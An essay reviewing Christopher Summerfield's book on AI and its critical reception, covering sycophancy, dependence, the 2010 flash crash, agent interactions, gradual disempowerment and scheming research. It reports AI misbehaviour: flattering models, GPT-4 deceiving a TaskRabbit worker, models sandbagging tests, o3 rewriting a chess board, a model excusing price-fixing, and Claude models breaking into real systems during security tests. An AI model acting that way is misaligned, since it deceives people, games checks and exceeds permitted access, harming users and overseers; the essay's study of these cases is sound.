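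Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford came closer to testing autopropaganda in 2025. People who discussed a real quarrel with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the model's answers more highly, and were more willing to use it again, than people who had talked to a less flattering one. Since developers train assistants on the answers people prefer, they may make them flattering without intending to.

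### Dependence

A nine-minute conversation can't show what years with a personal assistant would do. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on their opinions remained. That is a lot for one short chat, but the participants were paid and had no reason to go back to the model.

Summerfield told Publishers Weekly that personalisation would create "forms of dependence" between people and AI systems. He said on Machine Learning Street Talk that people talk much more about the risks to mental health than about the power this would give the companies that build the systems.

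In a 2025 trial by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier, spent less time with other people and depended on it more emotionally. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and the topics of conversation, but participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. The trial also didn't vary how closely the chatbot adapted to each user's beliefs. Summerfield's worry about dependence is plausible, but this trial can't establish that personalisation is the cause.

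### What models should say

Personalisation is tempting partly because people disagree about what a model should say. In the book, Summerfield wants AI to "represent minority views without giving false equivalence to extreme and moderate positions". The aim is reasonable, but somebody has to decide which views are extreme. When Publishers Weekly asked him about this, he replied that every media outlet with a broad audience has the same problem, and that this has led to different outlets for different politics. He saw the start of the same split in Grok, which Elon Musk promotes as an alternative to a "woke" ChatGPT.

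At Google DeepMind, Summerfield led a study of whether AI could help people who disagree find common ground. He and his colleagues published it in *Science* in 2024, with Michael Henry Tessler as first author. Small groups discussed contested political questions, and each member wrote down an opinion. A language model drafted several statements of what the group might agree on, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picked the winner. The members then criticised the winning statement, and the language model revised it.

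The experiments involved 5,734 people, who preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Group members' views often moved closer together, and the successful statements included dissenting opinions while respecting the majority's. The system personalised its predictions of each member's preferences but used them to find one text for everyone. But 56% is a modest lead, and agreeing on a paragraph is easier than agreeing on a policy that costs somebody money. Summerfield told Nautilus in 2025 that there was not yet much evidence that AI is good at bringing people together.

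### The flash crash

Summerfield told Nautilus that he worries most about AI systems interacting with each other. His main example in the book is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Two US regulators investigated, and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises their report.

Investors were already nervous that day about European government debt. At 2.32 pm in New York, a fund manager's program began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (bets on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas the same firm had once taken five hours over a sale at least as large, doing part of it by hand.

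High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very rapidly, were among the first buyers and built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts. Such firms don't like to hold many, so between 2.41 and 2.44 they sold about 2,000. They traded nearly 140,000 contracts in those three minutes. The fund's program set its selling rate by trading volume, so this made it sell faster. The price fell by about 3%.

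Then the high-frequency programs began passing the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The index fell another 1.7%, and the value of standing offers to buy E-minis shrank from $6 billion that morning to $58 million. At 2.45 and 28 seconds, an automatic safeguard stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied, and by 3.08 they had almost fully recovered.

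Some individual shares fared worse, because many firms' automatic systems had shut down and buyers had disappeared. Between 2.40 and 3.00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2.40 levels. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied the records of every account that traded E-minis that day and on the three days before. They found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. This supports Summerfield's case, because it suggests that a system can fail badly while its parts behave as usual. But the study also points to a more ordinary cause, which is that the high-frequency firms and other short-term traders never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Economists already had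 models in which a large enough sale causes a crash even without bad news, and on this reading the programs mainly made the crash faster.

### Agents and social norms

Summerfield expects people to have personal agents that deal with the world, and with other people's agents, on their behalf. In the podcast interview he said human societies have evolved norms that mostly prevent runaway conflict, although people sometimes go to war. He sees no reason to expect AI agents to have such norms, and doesn't know what else would prevent something like a flash crash among them.

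There is some reason to expect language models to follow norms, because they learn from human writing, which is full of norms, and developers train them to behave acceptably. The trading programs of 2010 had neither kind of training. But a model can identify a norm and still break it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude Fable 5 had made excuses for fixing prices in a business test, although it had earlier described price-fixing as unethical.

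Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, gave an early view of how agents interact in large numbers. The agents soon discussed their own consciousness and founded a mock religion, which some observers saw as the beginnings of a machine culture. The security firm Wiz then found that about 17,000 people were behind the site's 1.5 million registered agents and that nothing stopped a person from posting as an agent, so it was hard to tell how much of the culture came from the agents themselves.

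The comparison with markets works best for speed and for shared mistakes, since millions of agents may run on the same few models and go wrong in the same way at once. It works less well for how trouble spreads, because trading programs all respond to the same prices within a fraction of a second, whereas an agent booking a flight has little effect on one answering email. The remedies are also harder to apply to agents. The futures exchange could stop trading for five seconds, and stock exchanges cancelled the most absurd trades that evening, but nobody can pause every agent on the internet, and many of their actions would be hard to undo.

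Summerfield's other example is mass litigation. In some countries a person can make money by threatening baseless lawsuits, because defending a case costs more than settling it. Few people do this, since it takes legal knowledge and a lot of paperwork. If an agent could do it all from a few sentences of instruction, many more people might try, and the courts could not cope. This seems a more immediate danger than a flash crash among agents, because it needs no complicated interaction between them. Summerfield points out that it could happen even if every agent did exactly what its user wanted.

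### Gradual disempowerment

Summerfield said on Machine Learning Street Talk that his favourite recent paper on the longer-term danger is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which makes an argument he has long believed and discusses in the book. The paper argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. About 60% of US national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and a government that relies on its citizens' work has good reason to listen to them.

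If AI did most of the work, this reason would weaken. Companies that kept people in charge would lose out to those that didn't, so they could not easily avoid handing control to AI. The winners could use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which would make the change harder to stop. People might stay comfortable for a while but have less and less say. In the worst case, they couldn't afford land, energy or food. This could happen even if no AI system plotted against anyone and each did what its designers intended.

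Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction, which is hard to reconcile with the book's reassurance that AI is unlikely to destroy humanity. The two views are consistent only if Summerfield is ruling out a sudden takeover but not a slow loss of control. He compares the slow version to large corporations, which already follow their own incentives and which no single person can stop. He says corporations move slowly because people run them by email, whereas AI systems would interact at "warp speed". The comparison is also mildly encouraging, since governments have learned to restrain corporations to some extent.

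*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind and identifies uninterrupted progress in AI as a shared assumption. That assumption looks safer in 2026 than it did when Kulveit and colleagues wrote. The claim that people would fail to respond over what might be decades is weaker, because it depends on politics, and an argument from incentives can't settle it. The theory makes one prediction economists can check, that labour's share of income will fall towards zero.

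### Lessons from a chimp

Some researchers also fear that models will scheme, or covertly pursue goals that conflict with what people want. Summerfield thinks the evidence for this is poor. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the evidence from attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and caused great excitement by signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed. He found that a 16-sign "sentence" of Nim's was a jumble of requests for an orange, and that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

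Summerfield and colleagues, all at the UK AI Security Institute, complain that researchers who study scheming rely on anecdotes, lack proper controls and theory, and describe their results in exaggerated language. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a worker on the website TaskRabbit would solve a test designed to keep out robots. People who repeat it seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. In a well-known study of models that deliberately do badly on tests, the researchers had told or trained the models to do so.

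Other experiments give a model two conflicting goals, one of which sounds sinister, such as avoiding shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest trying the same design with desserts. A model told to recommend one dessert but given information that another was better might waver between them, and nobody would consider that a threat to humanity. They accept some of the evidence, including that OpenAI's model o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games against a stronger program. They say they want better experiments because the risk deserves to be taken seriously.

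Summerfield defends the duck test and expects sceptics to prove that a model isn't thinking, so it is surprising that in this paper he expects believers to prove that a model is scheming. There is a case for treating the two claims differently. Anyone can check whether a model has solved an equation, but we have to infer its goals from its behaviour, and a model can play many roles. The paper compares the model to an actor who plays a gangster, whose conduct on stage tells us little about what he would do at home.

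### Break-ins during tests

In 2026 models did real damage while playing a role. Anthropic's September assessment covers four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The test instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them online.

Anthropic had reported three of the incidents in July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. At the time it thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed everything was simulated. In September it admitted that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. It now found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had pursued the task recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done, no coordination with other agents and no goals beyond the task.

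These incidents were therefore not scheming, which involves concealment, and they fit Summerfield's worry about agents much better. They also weaken the comparison with an actor, since it matters less whether a system is only playing a role if its actions can do real harm.

An incident like this shows that a model can do harm in the real world without anyone trying to provoke it, but it doesn't show why the harm happened or how often to expect it. In its July report, which Constellation Research quotes in *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, Anthropic warned that the incidents were not "a controlled, experimental comparison". An experiment can isolate a cause by changing one thing at a time, though usually in an artificial setting.

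Anthropic later did both by rerunning the most serious incident from various points with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the systems were real made little difference to the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. *Lessons from a Chimp* recommends this kind of control, and the results counted against Anthropic's first explanation. But Anthropic was investigating its own product, and it has also asked METR, an independent evaluator, to examine the incidents.

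It is harder to establish how often such behaviour occurs. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident, and a much wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case from the UK AI Security Institute, Summerfield's employer. The institute had deliberately given a Claude model internet access for a security test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. In all these tests the models ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have, so the results can't show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

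## What the reviewers said

Publishers Weekly published the first review on 31 October 2024. It gave the book a star, called it "superlative" and placed it at the top of "a crowded field of AI primers". Most reviewers since have also liked the book. They disagree mainly about whether Summerfield is fair to AI sceptics.

### The explanations

Publishers Weekly, Kirkus Reviews, Library Journal and Booklist are trade magazines that booksellers and librarians read before deciding what to order. Their reviewers have about a paragraph to say whether ordinary readers will be able to follow a book, and all four thought they would follow this one. The Kirkus reviewer found it "clear-minded, accessible", and the Library Journal reviewer thought Summerfield summarises the concepts "without oversimplifying them". Booklist's *Book Review* (2025), a starred review of 1 March, gave the strongest praise,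 saying that no recent popular book on AI explained better to a lay reader how the systems are built and trained.

In an extract on Book Marks, a website that collects passages from reviews, the Washington Post's reviewer credits Summerfield with showing how today's models work "by first explaining what didn't work along the way". The book covers the General Problem Solver and its puzzle about foxes and chickens before it gets to ChatGPT, so readers know what problem the newer method solved.

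The same reviewer found the book "at times technical". The reviewer for the New York Journal of Books warned that it is "not always an easy read" and thought that anyone new to neuroscience or machine learning might struggle with some sections.

Ordinary readers can judge how clearly the book explains AI better than professional reviewers, who have already read several explanations of neural networks. On Goodreads, 261 people have given it an average of about 4.1 stars out of five, though people who choose to read a book about language models are more likely to enjoy one. One of them disliked the opening chapters because they thought the workings of a modern AI system were "probably just too complicated to explain in a few chapters". Another enjoyed the linguistics but still felt that ChatGPT "works by magic". A third wanted more detail about training. For at least some readers, Summerfield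 explained the history of AI more clearly than how it works.

The Goodreads reviews may not all be independent. Two of the longest, one in English and one in Italian five weeks later, use almost the same words to ask for more about health care and education and for a wider range of perspectives. One writer may have copied the other, or both may have used a chatbot, so the reviews probably shouldn't count as two opinions. Summerfield raises a related problem in his introduction, where he asks how we will know "who said what" once AI-generated commentary is everywhere.

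### Level-headed about what?

Joanna Kavenna begins her Literary Review article, *The Machine Who Knew Too Much*, by asking why so many technology experts warn us about AI while investing in it. She complains that most of the people who offer answers sound weird or evil or both, and she was delighted to find that Summerfield is "neither a wild-eyed utopian nor a doleful Cassandra". Publishers Weekly called him "remarkably levelheaded", and Booklist counted the book among "the most balanced and realistic assessments" of AI.

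The Kirkus reviewer presents Summerfield as more anxious. In that review, he is wary of the new models, fears that they are developing faster than the means of controlling them, and calls for coordinated research by developers, regulators and governments. One Goodreads reader got the impression that the scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity outnumber the ones in which it doesn't. But Brian Doherty, reviewing the book in the May 2026 issue of Reason, reports that Summerfield does not believe language models will destroy us.

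Summerfield gives some grounds for both readings. In the introduction, he compares humanity to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff and is still pedalling in mid-air, and writes that without a good deal of luck "it could end with a seismic crash". He is calmer by the end of the book. How worried a reviewer thinks he is may depend on which passage made the stronger impression.

In any case, being level-headed about doom is different from being even-handed about whether models think. Summerfield stands between the camps on the first question and takes a side on the second. That helps to explain how the Washington Post's reviewer, who admired his "clear-eyed curiosity", could also write, in the extract on Book Marks, that the book "glosses over some of the key arguments from AI critics". Doherty disagrees and says in Reason that Summerfield "engages seriously with skeptics". (The magazine's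 subheading loses a "not" and describes the sceptics as people who claim that the models really are thinking.)

The charge is hard to support for the harms that critics stress, since Summerfield covers invented facts in law and medicine, racial and gender bias, misinformation, scams and the "AI slop" that clogs search engines, according to Mitchell's review in the TLS. He also replies to critics who think that describing the brain as a computer degrades people. He told Nautilus that he wants to keep a notion of human difference, but that calling the metaphor oppressive is "a bit silly".

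Summerfield may have given less room to the resources AI consumes. A reader on Goodreads says the book never mentions graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computation in training, and never uses the word "compute". If that is right, the book can hardly give a fair account of objections to the electricity and water that data centres use. Summerfield knows of these objections, since he included energy, water and rare earth minerals when Nautilus asked him about his worries.

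The charge is strongest on the question of thinking. Mitchell complains that Summerfield treats people who doubt only today's models as exceptionalists. A Goodreads reader complains more rudely that he treats his opponents like creationists, and calls the duck test "hackneyed". Summerfield evidently knows what the critics think, and he named a chapter after Emily Bender's library, but he seems to describe their objections better than he answers them.

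### Endorsements and trimmed quotations

The publisher, Penguin Random House, lists extracts from reviews alongside endorsements by well-known people. Endorsements are a different kind of evidence, because publishers usually ask for them before a book comes out, and they print only the favorable ones.

Five endorsers of Summerfield's book work on or write about AI or the mind. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, calls it "a brilliant guide to the most important technology of our times". The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks it is "by far the best guide" to what he calls a newly emerging species. Brian Christian considers Summerfield "perfectly situated" to write about machines that are so like and unlike us. The neuroscientist Anil Seth praises the book's "clarity, insight, and wit". The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge is the most restrained, telling readers that they may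 end up alarmed, excited or indifferent, but should read the book before they decide.

Several of the five who recommended the book have professional links to Summerfield. Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, where Summerfield worked, Christian wrote his doctorate under Summerfield, and Wooldridge is also a professor at Oxford. Their praise may be sincere, but none of them was likely to write a hostile review. The five's support is more informative because they disagree with one another about AI. Russell signed the 2023 open letter that, as Kavenna recalls, asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, while Suleyman's job is to build such systems. That both recommend the book suggests Summerfield treats the dispute over AI's dangers fairly. None of the five is a linguist, so their support doesn't strengthen his case against Chomsky.

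Penguin Random House also trimmed the reviews. It quotes the Washington Post on how the book "demystifies ChatGPT" but leaves out the sentence about critics, and it quotes the New York Journal of Books without the warning about difficulty. Its extract from Publishers Weekly begins with the single word "Provocative", as if that described the whole book, but the original review applies the word only to Summerfield's argument about human learning. The 2026 paperback adds a line from the New York Times that describes the book without judging it. Such trimming is normal in publishing, but anyone who learned about the book's reception from its cover would miss almost every criticism.

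### A book about something that keeps changing

In Reason, Doherty sympathises with Summerfield's main practical difficulty, which is that a book from a large publisher can take more than a year to get from manuscript to shop, and AI keeps changing in the meantime. Summerfield tried to address this with an afterword, which reports that models have become better at carrying out tasks for their users and more useful for crime and fraud. A Goodreads reader wrote in January 2026 that the book was still a "snapshot from 2023".

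Summerfield has a partial defence. The three worries he repeated to Metacast in 2025 depend on how people and institutions will use the models, so a better model does not make them obsolete. The same is true of a point that the Publishers Weekly reviewer picked out. Summerfield thinks better technology will never settle when a model should give a definite answer and when it should present a question as open, because that requires a judgment on which people differ.

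His statements about what the models can do have held up less well. A reader on Goodreads quotes a passage in which Summerfield describes a growing suspicion that AI is "hitting a wall". He writes that the models had overtaken the average person at quizzes and programming but were "stubbornly below" the enthusiasts and the professionals. He adds that "we are still waiting" for a Eureka moment, a result so new that nobody could mistake it for a rearrangement of the training data. Such a result had come by October 2026, when a Claude model found its algorithm for 3-SAT.

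The more excitable introduction has aged better than this cautious passage. There Summerfield recalls move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in 2016 against Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players. Commentators thought the program had broken down, but the move led to its victory. Summerfield writes that the "more starry-eyed" people in AI are hoping for a move 37 in language, and so in all the human knowledge that language can express. He also quotes a 2021 prediction by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that within ten years chatbots would do the work of an expert in any field, and concludes that Altman "might just be right".

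A passage about work also looks doubtful now. The reader on Goodreads quotes Summerfield as finding "some cause for cautious optimism" that societies can share the gains from AI evenly, because studies showed that it helped the least skilled workers most. In one of them, professionals wrote press releases, reports and delicate emails with and without ChatGPT. Those who had done worst on a first task almost doubled their marks when they used it, and those who had done best gained nothing. A model that writes about as well as a competent professional would be expected to have this effect, because it can do little to improve the work of better writers. But a model that can solve a problem specialists couldn't solve is useful to specialists too, and they may then gain more than anyone else. We can't tell from the old studies whether the least skilled workers will still get most of the gains.

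Readers have disagreed about whether Summerfield underestimates or overestimates the pace of AI progress. One wrote on Goodreads in April 2025 that he might be underestimating how fast AI would change. In December 2025, another objected that he assumes, without argument, that the problems of language models will be solved within a few years. The second reader was right to ask for an argument, but the first has so far been closer to the truth about the models' abilities.

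### Specialists and general reviewers

Mitchell, who wrote a popular guide to AI in 2019, gave the book a mixed but friendly review in the TLS of 16 May 2025. She found it "entertaining and enlightening", admired its breadth and called its account of how models differ from people insightful. She thought Summerfield was clear about which side he takes on whether the models think, but "not wholly convincing". Michael Spezio of Scripps College in California reviewed the book in *Science* on 7 March 2025.

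General reviewers and specialists differ most over the claim that models think. The Kirkus reviewer reports Summerfield's conclusion that whatever the models are doing looks a lot like thinking, but doesn't discuss it, while Mitchell asks whether looking like thinking is enough. Similarly, the Publishers Weekly reviewer cites, as a sign of level-headedness, Summerfield's opinion that language models will probably never be sentient because they can't experience physical sensation. A philosopher would want to know why sentience needs a body, and how this opinion fits with Summerfield's agnosticism about machine consciousness. Summerfield could hold both views, since people can think something unlikely without being able to check it, but his opinion about sentience needs an argument, and the reviewer doesn't ask for one.

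A reviewer can tell whether an explanation is clear by reading it, but checking whether it is correct requires evidence from outside the book, and a paragraph in a trade magazine has no room for that. Even specialists are reliable judges only in their own subject. Mitchell, a computer scientist, pressed Summerfield hard on what today's models can be said to do, but she also wrote, as her own opinion, that language models have put "the final nail in the coffin" of Chomsky's theory. Futrell and Mahowald, who are much keener on language models than most other linguists, don't go nearly that far. Someone who knew the book only from Mitchell's review in the TLS would think that one of its most disputed claims was settled.
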